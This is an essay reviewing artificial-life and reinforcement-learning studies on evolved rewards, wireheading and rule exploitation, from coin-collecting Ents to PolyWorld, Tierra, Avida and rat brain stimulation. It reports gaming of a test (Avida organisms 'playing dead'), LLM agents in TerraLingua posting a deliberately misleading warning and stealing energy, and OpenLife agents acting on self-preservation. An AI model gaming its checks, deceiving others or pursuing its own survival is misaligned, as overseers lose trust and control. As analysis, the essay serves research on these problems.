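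The food weight rose almost to its maximum of 10 in both species. The movement weight became positive in prey and negative in predators, which burn far more energy and seldom eat. In both studies, then, populations evolved a reward for movement where moving took fairly little energy, which makes pure drift a less likely explanation for the earlier result.

Surprisingly, although some prey evolved a fear of predators, more evolved a positive reward for seeing them. The social reward, for seeing other prey, evolved more consistently and tended towards its maximum. In the family trees of the five runs, groups that feared predators almost always had the social reward too, and many of them descended from groups with positive rewards for seeing both predators and other prey.

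Kanagawa and Doya then varied the danger. They changed the width of the predators' mouths. In a separate set of runs, they stopped the predators from evolving, which left the predators with weights near zero and little ability to hunt. Finally, they replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls.

| Danger | Average number of prey | Fear | Social reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators with small mouths | 308 | In a minority | Rare |
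| Predators with medium mouths (the default) | 276 | In a minority | In most prey |
| Predators with large mouths | 263 | In most prey | In most prey |
| Predators that do not evolve | 319 | In most prey | Rare |
| Pitfalls | 363 | Rare | Not classified |

Fear was more common when predators hunted better, but it also evolved more steadily against the clumsy predators that did not evolve. Prey could escape these predators more easily, so it was worth learning to avoid them.

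### Did any of these rewards harm the agents that had them?

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* relates each reward weight to the number of children an agent left, which the earlier study did not do. In the default world, prey with a stronger liking for predators (a higher w_pred) tended to have more children and were less likely to be eaten. Predators caught them more often from the front, but less often overall. These prey followed predators, which cannot see behind themselves. Following predators may also have led them to food, since the predators were chasing other prey. In any case, predators ate only about 1 percent of prey.

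Prey had the most children when w_pred was around 6 or around −10, and fewer in between. That might explain why populations split, since a lineage that moved gradually from liking predators to fearing them would have to pass through the less successful middle values.

The pitfalls are a more extreme case. Touching one took 50 units of energy from an agent, often enough to kill it at once, and more than 80 percent of agents died this way. Even so, the agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pitfalls, and those with a stronger liking for them had more children. Most of the population crowded into the safe areas, so food piled up around the edges of the pits. The agents that went there had plenty to eat, although they often died.

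So a reward can look disastrous and still increase the number of descendants. These correlations could mislead, because several weights were changing over the same generations and a weight that merely spread alongside a good one could look helpful. Still, the correlations are the opposite of what we would expect if the liking for predators or pitfalls were harmful and selection had failed to remove it.

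In the world with small-mouthed predators, the prey's food weight took negative values, so eating was a punishment. Kanagawa and Doya attribute the negative food and social weights to this world being safer and more crowded. A birth fails when there is no free space nearby, so prey reproduce more easily if they stay in empty areas. This explains the negative social weight better than the negative food weight. The negative food weight could have harmed the prey that carried it, but the study does not relate it to how many children they had.

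### No way to reach the signal

Neither study gave its agents a way to wirehead. An agent can act only by applying forces to its body. The program calculates the reward as a weighted sum of the food the agent has eaten, its motor output and, in the prey and predator world, its sensor readings. The agent cannot change the weights, which stay fixed for life, or how the sum is calculated, and it has no action that fakes a reading.

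The agents did have rewards that were easy to get. Apart from movement, the clearest example is contact with other prey. A prey with the maximum social weight receives 0.1 × 10 × 1 = 1 unit of reward for every step it spends touching another prey in front of it, so ten steps of contact give it as much reward as a meal gives an agent with the maximum food weight. An agent could easily neglect its food for this reward, but it would still need a real neighbour. The reset button that Metoyer gave to artificial agents needed nothing outside the agent. No agent in either study had an equivalent, which would be an extra output that used some energy to set the reward to its maximum.

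## What happens when a reward outlives its use?

Kanagawa and Doya started every reward weight near zero, so their runs show which rewards arise, but not what happens to a population that already has a reward when conditions make that reward harmful. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, gave simulated creatures a reward for collecting useless coins, then added more and more coins to their world. When the rewards stayed fixed, every population died out. When mothers could pass on altered rewards, most populations survived, unless the creatures' bodies were also evolving and the coins increased quickly.

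Coins never helped the creatures, so the coin reward is not strictly vestigial. But a population with a vestigial reward would be in the same position, because its members would keep learning to pursue something that doesn't improve their fitness.

### A flood of coins

The creatures, called Ents, live on a flat surface where plants grow. They eat the plants, and sometimes each other, and live for at most 200 simulated seconds. An Ent that is large enough and has stored enough energy can become ready to give birth, and then gives birth when another Ent touches it. The simulation doesn't use a score to choose which Ents reproduce. A newborn has enough energy to last about ten seconds without eating.

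The Ents learn with PPO from this reward:

reward = 0.3 × f + 1 × b + 0.3 × c + 0.1 × x − p

Here f is the mass of food eaten, b is the number of offspring produced, and c is the change in the number of coins the Ent holds. The term x covers three other things that Ents can exchange, and p is pain, which is 1 for an early death and 0.3 for a bite. The numbers in front of the terms are reward coefficients, equivalent to Kanagawa and Doya's weights. Bailey chose them by trial and error, looking for a population that could sustain itself and would also try to collect coins.

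Because c is a net change, an Ent loses as much reward by dropping a coin as it gains by picking it up again. An Ent therefore gains nothing by repeating the two actions, whereas some of Metoyer's agents got stuck doing so with their key. To get more reward from coins, an Ent has to collect more of them, which takes time and energy away from eating and mating.

At first, ten coins fell every ten seconds. To find the supply at which populations die out, Bailey tested ten constant supplies between 0 and 80 coins per ten seconds, running each ten times. The Ents in these runs had stopped learning and acted on trained habits. Supplies of up to 30 did no harm, and at 50 or more the population always died out. Between those levels, the risk of extinction rose with the supply.

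A population's decline makes its situation worse because fewer Ents share the same number of coins. With 60 coins per ten seconds, 100 Ents have 0.6 coins each to chase. If half of them die, the survivors have 1.2 each and spend even more of their time collecting.

### Six conditions

In the main experiment, the supply rose steadily:

coins per ten seconds = 10 + k × t

where t is the time in seconds and k is 0.014 for a fast rise or 0.0097 for a slow one. The supply passed 50 after about 2,900 seconds in the fast runs and 4,100 in the slow ones. Each run lasted up to 20,000 seconds.

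Bailey varied whether the Ents' genes evolved, whether the Ents kept learning, and whether mothers updated the reward coefficients they passed on. The table gives the share of populations that survived and, where none did, the average time to extinction.

| Condition | Fast rise | Slow rise |
|---|---|---|
| No learning or evolution | 0% (5,020 s) | 0% (6,192 s) |
| Gene evolution | 0% (3,920 s) | 0% (4,940 s) |
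| Learning | 0% (7,925 s) | 0% (9,970 s) |
| Learning and gene evolution | 0% (5,940 s) | 0% (8,930 s) |
| Learning and reward updating | 83% | 80% |
| Learning, reward updating and gene evolution | 0% (7,340 s) | 75% |

Each figure comes from 10 or 12 populations. One caption in the manuscript swaps the fast and slow rates, as the text and the extinction times show. When the supply stayed at ten coins, every population survived in all six conditions, so the rising supply caused the extinctions.

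None of the 80 populations with fixed rewards survived. In 40 of them, the Ents had stopped learning, so the reward no longer changed their behavior, and they died from habits it had trained earlier. The other 40 populations kept learning and lasted longer, but they were still learning from the same reward function.

Bailey points out that an Ent could have earned more reward by collecting fewer coins, eating and breeding more, and avoiding the penalty for an early death. The Ents did not discover this before their populations collapsed. The settings of the learning algorithm suggest that they also had little incentive to. An Ent acts 50 times a second, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99. The penalty of 1 for starving ten seconds from now is therefore worth

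1 × 0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

while a coin one second away is worth

0.3 × 0.99^50 ≈ 0.18

so the coin counts for more than 25 times as much as the Ent's own death. The Ents were in much the same position as the shortsighted wirehead that keeps stimulating itself until it is too late to find a meal.

Gene evolution shortened the average time to extinction by 10 to 25 percent in every fixed-reward comparison. When the supply rose fast and mothers updated rewards, it cut survival from 83 percent to zero. Bailey suggests that when coins are already straining a population, harmful gene combinations do more damage than helpful ones do good, and the population collapses before reward updating can save it.

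A slow rise gave both processes time to work. In one representative run, the Ents' maximum body mass fell from 25 to about 14 kilograms, their maximum lifespan fell from 200 to 118 seconds, and they began to breed at a much smaller size. These populations became the largest in any of the experiments. They eventually collected nearly every coin without collapsing, because their bodies had changed so much that they could survive a habit that was fatal to the original Ents.

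### How mothers update rewards

Bailey calls the updating method RULE, short for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation. It works as follows.

1. A newborn inherits its mother's coefficient for every reward. The pain coefficient never changes, which gives the others a fixed point of comparison.
2. It also inherits a set of expectations, which give the total reward an Ent should have received from each source by a given age, in brackets of 20 seconds.
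3. During its life, the Ent keeps a running total of the reward it gets from each source.
4. If it becomes a mother, it compares each total with the expectation for its age. Where the total is higher, it raises both the coefficient and the expectation by small fixed amounts. Where the total is lower, it reduces both.
5. The offspring inherits the adjusted values.

The coefficient for coins changes by 0.0114 each time. Suppose a mother has a coefficient of 0.3 and has received 6 units of reward from coins by the age of 90 seconds, while her inherited expectation for that age is 8. Her offspring's coefficient is then 0.2886. A line of descent needs about 24 more downward changes than upward ones to get from 0.3 to 0.03.

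These steps don't depend on whether coins help the mother. A mother who has collected more coins than expected passes on a larger coin reward, even if collecting them has harmed her. Early in the runs, some lineages increased their coin reward this way, and their coin coefficients rose above 0.3.

The coefficient fell across the population because mothers make these changes only when they give birth. Ents that spent their time on coins left fewer offspring than those that collected little, so mothers lowered the coefficient more often than they raised it. Bailey describes the process as effectively a majority vote. If 60 of 100 births are to mothers who collected less than expected and 40 to mothers who collected more, the newborns' average coefficient will be about 0.002 lower than their mothers'.

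By the end of the runs, the coin coefficient averaged between 0.03 and 0.04, while the coefficients for eating and reproducing had barely changed. The Ents still picked up coins they happened to be near, but they no longer left food or possible mates to get them. Some populations died out anyway, because they had become so small that a run of bad luck could wipe them out.

Part of the fall may come from RULE's arithmetic. The running total measures reward, so an Ent with a smaller coin coefficient gets a smaller total from the same number of coins. The Ent is then more likely to fall short of its expectation and reduce the coefficient again, although the expectation also falls a little each time. Bailey found that large adjustments always drove the coefficients to their limits, and used smaller ones to avoid this. This feedback can't be the whole explanation, because when Bailey made the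 coins beneficial, the coefficient rose from the same starting value.

### Vitamins, poison and unfamiliar coins

In those further experiments, Bailey kept the reward updating, left out gene evolution, and gave the coins direct effects. "Vitamins" added energy and made an Ent more likely to become ready to give birth, while "poison" did the reverse. The coin coefficient again started at 0.3.

All 12 populations with vitamins survived. The coin coefficient rose to its maximum of 1 in about 4,000 seconds with strong vitamins and 8,000 with weak ones.

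The vitamin runs also contain the closest case in these experiments to a useful reward losing its use. As the Ents came to rely on vitamins, the coefficient for eating fell from about 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and to 0.04 with weak ones. RULE can therefore weaken a reward that kept earlier generations alive. This could be dangerous if the vitamins ran out, because the Ents would have to go back to eating plants with very little reward for doing so.

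Poison was a harder test, because the Ents started out with a strong habit of collecting it. With weak poison and a slow rise, 75 percent of populations survived, and the coefficient fell to 0.01. With a fast rise, none of the 12 survived, and they lasted about 5,000 seconds on average. Bailey describes a race between the harm from the poison and the change in behaviour, which the faster rise decided. (The manuscript is inconsistent about whether the fast runs also used a stronger poison, so speed may not be the only reason for the difference.)

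Bailey also trained a population that had never seen coins and had a coin coefficient of 0.001. When useless coins began to fall, the Ents picked up a few by chance, and the coefficient stayed near zero for the full 20,000 seconds. When vitamins fell instead, the coefficient started to rise within about 2,000 seconds and reached its maximum after about 15,000. So abundance alone did not cause the populations to develop a taste for useless objects.

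### Selection on the coin reward

All of this is proxy-seeking. The coins are real, and an Ent gets the reward only by picking one up or receiving one from another Ent. It cannot make its coins more rewarding by altering the coefficient it was born with, nor can it set the reward signal to its maximum.

The extinctions are strong evidence that a harmless reward can become lethal when the world changes, but they are not evidence that survival selection fails to remove such a reward. Bailey's list of genes includes the reward coefficients, but it marks only other traits, such as body mass, lifespan and stomach size, as evolving. In the runs with gene evolution and fixed rewards, every newborn therefore had the same coin coefficient, 0.3, and none could value coins less than its parents did. In the terms of the rescue calculation, the rate of mutation to resistance was zero.

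In the runs with RULE, the coefficients varied and offspring inherited them, but the variation came from changes that mothers acquired during their lives, which followed the mothers' own behaviour. Ordinary mutation has no such direction, so a mother who had done well by ignoring coins would be as likely to have a mutant child that liked them more as one that liked them less. RULE's success therefore does not show that random mutation and selection would have worked in time.

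The Ents also shared a single neural network, which learned from the experience of the whole population. The network's inputs included what an Ent saw, its energy and the coins it held, but not its reward coefficients. Two Ents in the same situation would therefore behave alike even if one had a coin coefficient of 0.5 and the other 0.05.

A low coefficient gave its carrier no advantage over its neighbours. Mothers who collected few coins may have done so because of where they lived, and their young, born beside them, would tend to have similar experiences. These births lowered the average coefficient, and the shared network then learned to collect fewer coins for all agents. Letting the coefficients mutate in this world would not be enough to test selection, because selection can act only if carriers of different rewards behave differently.

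Most of the limitations Bailey lists concern RULE. The initial rewards are somewhat arbitrary, and RULE can adjust only existing rewards. Nobody has shown how it could recognise something new in the world and create a reward for it. The Ents have few actions, so the method might not scale to more complex worlds. RULE would also need another way to pass on changes among agents that don't reproduce.

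Bailey also considers whether RULE could lead to reward hacking. Behaviour affects the coefficients, so a learning process might in principle change behaviour to raise them. A check under constant conditions showed no systematic rise. Bailey suggests that the demands of survival may keep hacking under control, but leaves the question open for richer worlds. The check is weak because these Ents discount the future so steeply that they would have almost no incentive to work towards a better-rewarded daughter, even if they understood how.

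The Ents quickly exploited a mistake that benefited them immediately. In an early version of the program, a sign error made moving backwards add energy instead of using it up. The Ents soon learned to live without eating by reversing in tight circles as fast as they could.

### The missing experiment

A simulation can test whether survival selection removes an outdated reward only if the reward weights mutate randomly and each agent's weights shape its own behaviour. In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues (2005) compared static and changing environments and found that agents needed both learning and evolution to adapt. Bailey's fixed-reward populations had both and still died, which suggests that whether evolution can change the reward matters a great deal. The recent system by Bolouri and colleagues lets whole reward functions evolve, but births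 and deaths do not decide which ones survive, so a reward for useless coins could thrive.

Kanagawa and Doya's simulations already have most of what is needed to study this question. The reward weights mutate, and each agent has its own neural network, which learns only from the rewards set by that agent's weights. Newborns inherit no skills, so inborn behaviour cannot make up for a bad reward and protect it from selection.

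Selection on rewards doesn't guarantee that a population survives. A revised version of *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* describes a run in which predators with large mouths died out after about two million steps. Just before they died out, their rewards for eating and for seeing prey were high, and the number of prey had suddenly fallen. In the runs where such predators survived, their reward for eating tended to become negative, which may have stopped them from destroying their food supply. This is only one extinction, and eating never stopped being useful to an individual predator, but it suggests that rewards that evolve freely through births and deaths can still destroy the population that carries them.

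The missing experiment would add coins to this kind of world. Each coin would provide energy at first, and the coin weight would start near zero, so any reward for coins would have to evolve. Once most agents had a strongly positive weight, the coins would stop providing energy and their supply would begin to rise. The coin reward would then be fully vestigial, and copies of the population could continue under four sets of rules.

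| Rule for the coin weight once coins are useless | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Newborns inherit it with random mutations | Whether ordinary selection can remove the reward in time |
| Newborns inherit it without mutations | Whether the differences already present are enough |
| All newborns receive the same weight | How long a population lasts if the reward cannot change |
| Mothers adjust it by RULE | Whether directed changes work faster than random ones |

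A dummy weight that mutates in the same way but has no effect on reward would show how far drift alone can move a weight. The experimenter would also have to count each agent's offspring and compare agents alive at the same time, to see whether those with a lower coin weight leave more.

An experimenter who tests only one mutation rate could easily mistake a badly chosen rate for a general failure of selection. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) tested a range of rates in a world where agents' behaviour evolves. Populations died out when mutations were very small, because agents could not develop new behaviour, and when mutations were very large, because the population became unstable.

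Runs that end in extinction must count as results, because extinction is one of the main outcomes here. In the revised predator study, Kanagawa and Doya analysed only 5 of 13 runs at the highest food supply because so many ended in extinction, which is reasonable for a study of which rewards evolve. Ten runs per condition, as in most of Bailey's experiments, may be too few. If the true chance of rescue were 26 percent, ten runs would produce no survivors about one time in twenty.

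The same set-up could test wireheading if each agent had an extra action that used some energy and set its reward signal to the maximum, and if mutation could change the strength of this effect. That might well be a harder test than the coins, because every newborn would have unlimited access to the action from its first step. Each coin can reward only one agent at a time, and the experimenter can raise the supply gradually, giving the population time to change.

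## Can agents with no inner reward cheat a survival-only simulation?

An agent with no reward signal cannot wirehead, because it has nothing to stimulate. It can still exploit mistakes in the rules of its world. Bailey's Ents, for example, gained energy by reversing in circles because of a sign error. They learned this behavior, but a creature that never learns could have got the same benefit from a mutation that made it drive backwards.

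In a simulation, a creature that raises its energy through a bug may leave as many descendants as one that raises it by eating, because the energy number decides whether the creature dies and often whether it can breed. Exploiting such a bug resembles overwriting a reward signal, since energy is only a number in a program. But a reward signal affects only what its owner learns, so the owner can starve while the signal stays at its maximum.

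*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. In many of them, creatures maximised a score in unwanted ways, for instance by growing tall and falling over when the score was average speed. Those failures depend on a score, but other anecdotes involve bugs in the simulated physics, which would remain if the score were removed. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual swimmers in the 1990s, found that some twitched small body parts so fast that calculation errors accumulated and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims scored his creatures, but the same errors would help an unscored creature reach its food.

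### Free children in PolyWorld

PolyWorld's organisms learn without any reward, and nothing scores them once their population sustains itself. In early runs, many of these populations were what Yaeger called "indolent cannibals". The organisms hardly moved from where they were born, and they mated with their neighbours, fought and killed them, and ate the bodies.

This worked because each birth added energy to the simulation. According to Yaeger's web page *Polyworld Movies*, parents contributed no energy to a child, the program gave every newborn a good supply, and a dead organism turned into food. Suppose two parents together use 10 units of energy to mate and to kill their child, which is born with 100. If its body yields even half of that, the parents gain 40 units without looking for food. For a while Yaeger got only populations that did this, and he began to worry.

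Yaeger responded by making parents give each child part of their own energy, with the fraction set by their genes. A newborn's body could then provide no more energy than its parents had put in. The static colonies never came back, though clusters and moving swarms still appeared. Cannibals also appeared occasionally near the corners of the world, where clumsy organisms tend to get stuck.

Pichler and Cañamero's design in *An Evolving Ecosystems Approach to Generating Complex Agent Behaviour* included a similar charge from the start, and a corpse in their world contains only what the dead agent had set aside for offspring.

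The cannibalism turns out to have been the less important part of the PolyWorld story. When Yaeger removed the food that dead organisms left behind, the same kind of colony still evolved. Yaeger concluded that its main advantage was a ready supply of mates. Why, then, did charging the parents make such a difference? One possibility is that the newborn's energy was valuable even if nobody ate the newborn. An organism could live on its free supply, mate with a neighbour before it ran out, and leave children with fresh supplies of their own. A lineage might carry on like this without foraging at all. (This assumes that births were still free when Yaeger removed the corpses.)

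Another early population, the "edge runners", circled the border of the world, where they kept meeting mates and the bodies of other runners. They bred so fast that the population reached the program's maximum, which stopped organisms with other habits from reproducing. With a fixed population limit, fast breeding also shuts out competitors, whether or not the designer intended it. A later mutation made the edge runners run for most of their lives and then stop, so that they could produce three or four offspring with runners who were still passing by.

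### Borrowed code in Tierra

The organisms in Tierra, which Tom Ray built in 1990, are short computer programs that copy themselves. They have no senses, goals or reward, and they compete for processor time and memory. Tierra deletes the oldest programs and those that make the most errors. Copying is deliberately unreliable, so mutants keep appearing.

A Tierra program jumps to another part of its code by searching for a matching pattern of instructions, called a template. The search can also find a match in a neighbouring program, and Lehman and colleagues describe how parasites evolved from this. A parasite has lost its own copying code, so it reproduces by running a neighbour's copying code on its own instructions. Because it is shorter than a complete program, it takes less work to copy, but it can reproduce only if it has a suitable neighbour.

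Hosts whose templates no longer matched were immune to parasites until the parasites evolved new matches. Hyper-parasites then appeared, which captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. Some programs came to rely on sharing code with identical neighbours, and cheaters evolved that stole processor time from these groups.

Ray did not treat any of this as a fault to repair. He had hoped for an alien tree of life and expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the program before anything interesting happened. Instead, a complex ecology appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. But much like the PolyWorld cannibals, the parasites reproduced with fewer resources than reproduction normally required, because a rule allowed something its author had not foreseen.

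### Playing dead in Avida

Avida is a later system of self-copying programs. Its organisms can run faster, and so reproduce faster, by performing certain computations. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without them also evolving to reproduce faster. So whenever a mutation occurred, he had the system pause and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

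Replication rates stayed level for a time and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Lehman and colleagues described this as "playing dead". In the main environment, these organisms replicated faster than their ancestors.

Ofria next used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main environment. Organisms then evolved to perform the useful computations only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test. Ofria tested only new mutants, so once such an organism passed by chance, its exact copies could keep reproducing faster without being tested again. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent during the experiment and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than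 its ancestors.

Unlike PolyWorld, Avida is not an example of a pure survival world going wrong, because Ofria had reintroduced an explicit criterion. He added a measurement and a rule that used it to decide which organisms to remove. The organisms evolved a way to do well on the measurement while defeating its purpose.

### Atari games without points

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, tried to get useful behaviour from survival and reproduction alone. They took standard tests for learning agents, mostly Atari games and simulated robots, and removed the rewards. Each organism is a small neural network that plays its own copy of the game and occupies one cell in a row. At every step it has some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in a neighbouring cell, but the attempt fails if that cell is full. The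 organism dies when something in the game kills it. Nothing it does in the game changes its chance of reproducing at a given step, so it can leave more copies only by living longer.

The simplest test was balancing a pole on a cart, with the organisms living in a row of 32 cells. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 steps on average. Soon after the 300th, one appeared that never dropped the pole. Its descendants filled the row and deaths stopped. Once every cell holds an organism that cannot die, births and evolution must stop too.

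In the games, organisms often survived by avoiding the contest.

| Task | What ends an organism's life | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The opponent scores a point | It holds its paddle where the opponent always returns the ball, so the rally never ends |
| Boxing, strict version | The opponent lands one punch | It stands in a corner punching, and the opponent keeps walking into the punches and backing away |
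| Boxing, milder version | The opponent takes the lead, or the match ends | It stays ahead but avoids an early win, and lets the two-minute clock run down |
| Space Invaders | The aliens destroy its ship, or the last alien dies | It kills every alien but one, then dodges that one's fire |
| Robot arm that must touch targets | It runs out of energy, which it gains from targets | It spins rapidly, sweeping through every place a target could be |

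The Space Invaders organism stalls because, under the rules that Schmidgall and Hays wrote, its life ends when it wins by clearing the last alien. A human player would say that stalling misses the point of the game.

They dealt with the unwanted strategies by changing the conditions for survival. When moving used up the robot arm's energy, it went back to moving slowly and precisely to each target. In Pong, organisms now had to score at regular intervals or starve. The new organisms found a way to bounce the ball off the side of the paddle at an angle that let them score repeatedly and never concede a point. This again exploited a predictable opponent, but this time it also produced the best possible score. In the tank game BattleZone, organisms without hunger drove around aimlessly and avoided the enemy, since destroying tanks makes the game harder. When organisms had to destroy tanks to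 eat, they destroyed a median of 102 over five lives, comparable with many of the best results from agents trained on the score.

Schmidgall and Hays found that tasks with a hunger requirement were less open to exploitation. But a hunger requirement also reintroduces the designer's goal, because organisms that must score points or die are selected for scoring points, even if the program never totals their points. Their method has no reward signal for an organism to tamper with, but the designer still specifies a goal through the rules for dying, and may specify it badly.

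### Agents that bring habits with them

Researchers can now fill a survival world with language-model agents that can already reason and talk. These agents usually don't learn from a reward inside the simulation, but they already have dispositions from earlier training, part of which used rewards. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence about what survival selection produces from scratch.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents on a grid where moving uses energy, reproducing takes 150 units of it, and agents die when they run out. The prompt described the world and the available actions but set no goal. In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food on the grid. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83 percent of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku agents shared energy in 83 percent. When the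 prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent. The percentages in this test are all multiples of a sixth, so each probably comes from only about six trials.

If hunger and death in the simulation had built this disposition, a change of wording would not have had such an effect on it. Masumori and Ikegami themselves attribute it to the models' training on large amounts of text. Births and deaths could not have changed it much either, because agents that run on the same model with the same instructions have little inherited variation for selection to act on.

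*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to survival selection. Its agents gather food, die when their energy or their allotted 100 steps run out, and pass on personality traits with mutations. They can also leave written notes, called artifacts, for others to find. One agent posted a warning that food was sparse in the south, and wrote in its recorded reasoning that it aimed to mislead others and keep the way clear for itself. Others stole energy. These agents cheated each other, but with actions that the rules openly provided. Such conduct was rare, and *TerraLingua* attributes the agents' general friendliness to training that rewards models for cooperation.

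The most harmful motivation in *TerraLingua* came from the experimenters. When the prompt encouraged creativity and innovation, agents wrote many artifacts but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations lasted only 108 steps on average, compared with 1,671 under minimal guidance. The creative populations died out in little more than one maximum lifespan, so selection had almost no time to help them. Selection also couldn't weaken the instruction, because every agent received the same one and no child could inherit a weaker version. The same was true of the coin reward in Bailey's fixed-reward populations.

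In another condition, agents could write artifacts but nobody could read them afterwards, and they still wrote an average of 3.3 each. An agent can take only one action per step, so writing them wasted steps. The habit persisted because it came from the language model, which did not evolve.

In two other recent systems, agents risk death but cannot reproduce. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), agents use energy for every word they generate and gain it by answering exam questions. Their explicit goal, set in the prompt, is to maximise either their own energy or the group's. They rarely sabotaged each other when they could, though some gave self-serving advice when competing.

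In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents access to the real internet and a budget, and counted running out of budget as death. They also removed or reversed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation, which makes it harder to tell where any will to live came from. One agent spent most of its early daily budget on being woken every five minutes through the night. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let agents set it themselves. If only survival time counted, an agent could do very well by hardly ever waking up.

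### Is exploiting the rules reward hacking?

From the designer's side, Yaeger's case closely resembles reward hacking. The makers of the CoastRunners agent wanted a good race but wrote a rule about points, much as Yaeger wanted complex behaviour but wrote rules about energy and birth. Both got behaviour that satisfied the rules but wasn't what they intended. Yaeger then rewrote the rule, which is the usual remedy for reward hacking. Lehman and colleagues also connect their anecdotes about badly chosen scores to reward hacking, although they treat that term as another name for wireheading.

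The objection is that the cannibals in PolyWorld faked nothing. Reward hacking requires a reward that an agent can earn without achieving the reward's purpose, and the cannibals had no reward. If the purpose is leaving descendants, they achieved it. They differ from a boat that gets a high score by going in circles without finishing the race, because leaving many descendants is exactly what selection acts on.

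Tierra makes the objection more convincing. Whether the parasites were a bug or a discovery depended on what Ray hoped for, not on how they reproduced. If he had wanted a contest to write the most efficient self-contained copying program, the same parasites would have ruined it. So it seems better to say that these organisms exploited the rules and to keep "reward hacking" for cases with a reward, though the designer's problem is just as serious under either name. Avida is the hardest case to classify, because Ofria's test was a proxy and organisms did defeat it, but they had no reward signal and learned nothing from passing.

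Selection works against wireheading but favors exploits that increase reproduction. A habit of self-stimulation that reduces an agent's births by a tenth has almost no chance of taking over, even in a population as small as 150. By contrast, a single mutant that exploits a bug to have a tenth more offspring has roughly a 20 percent chance of founding a lasting lineage. If members of that lineage keep averaging a tenth more offspring than other agents, they will make up 99 percent of the population after about 100 generations.

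A longer run makes this worse. If one birth in 100,000 produces the exploit, a population of 150 has about a 26 percent chance of acquiring it permanently within 1,000 generations, and a 95 percent chance within 10,000. Designers of open-ended simulations want them to run as long as possible, which gives selection more time to remove waste but also more time to find exploitable mistakes in the rules.

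Once the designer repairs a rule, the old exploit usually becomes a waste of energy, and selection should start to remove it. This doesn't always happen. In an experiment in Aevol, another digital evolution system, researchers set a small penalty for secreting a substance that helped an organism's neighbours, waited for secretion to evolve, and then raised the penalty. Most populations soon stopped secreting, but some consistently continued when the researchers repeated the high-penalty stage many times. In those populations, the genes for secretion often overlapped with genes that the organisms needed to live, so a mutation that stopped secretion was likely to damage an essential gene too.

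## What do animals and people show?

Animals evolved without a score or a designer to repair the rules, and many of them learn from inner rewards. Selection has therefore had hundreds of millions of years to act against wireheading, though animals have rarely had anything like a button that triggers reward directly. Experiments in which researchers gave them one show how evolved learners use it. People have used drugs for much longer than such experiments have existed, and their drug use gives some evidence of how selection affects this behavior.

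### Rats that could stimulate their own brains

Wireheading in animals was first discovered by accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds was giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the spot where the last burst had come. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever. This is wireheading in the strict sense, because the current acts directly on the reward mechanism and nothing useful happens outside the rat's head.

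NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes an experiment in which the rats' lever worked for three hours and did nothing for half an hour. Olds and Milner recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. More pressing while the lever worked meant that current at that point in the brain was rewarding, and less pressing meant that it was punishing. When the electrodes were in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, the reward's control over the rats was "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used".

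Olds (1958) reports in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that a rat whose pedal did nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. The early presses happened because the pedal lay where the rat stood to look out of the box. A rewarding electrode raised the rate to at least 200 presses an hour. Electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus often produced 5,000 an hour, and the highest rate was 7,000. Rats with well-placed electrodes learned to use the pedal within a minute or two, and they kept up the same rate in daily one-hour sessions for as many months as Olds tested them.

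This setup meets all three conditions for accidental wireheading: the rat steps on the pedal by chance, the current comes at once, and the pedal stays where it is. Rewarding sites are also common. Stimulation was rewarding at 36 of 76 electrodes in the midbrain and forebrain, punishing at 11, and had no effect on motivation at 29.

Fast pressing might have been a compulsion caused by the small box, so Olds also put rats in a maze with the pedal at the end. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day and 12 seconds by the fourth. The rats had received no current that day before these runs, so something they remembered must have drawn them to the pedal. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid after every three stimulations to get three more. Well-fed rats tolerated much more painful shocks for stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours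 tolerated for food. Olds judged that the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as a day's hunger in some cases.

### Giving up food

The rats on the grid weren't choosing between food and the current, so none of this shows that a rat would starve for the current. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) offered hungry rats that choice in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. Summarizing this line of work in *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal reports that rats with continuous access to brief, intense stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus will work for it even if they miss their only chance to eat that day.

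Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested 16 rats with both food and water. For 30 minutes a day, a thirsty rat could press one lever for water and another, on the opposite wall, for stimulation. It got no water at any other time. After four days and a period of recovery, the rat went through the same procedure hungry, with food pellets in place of water. Rossi and Stutz counted a rat as depriving itself if it pressed for water or food less than half as often as before on all four days, with no improvement.

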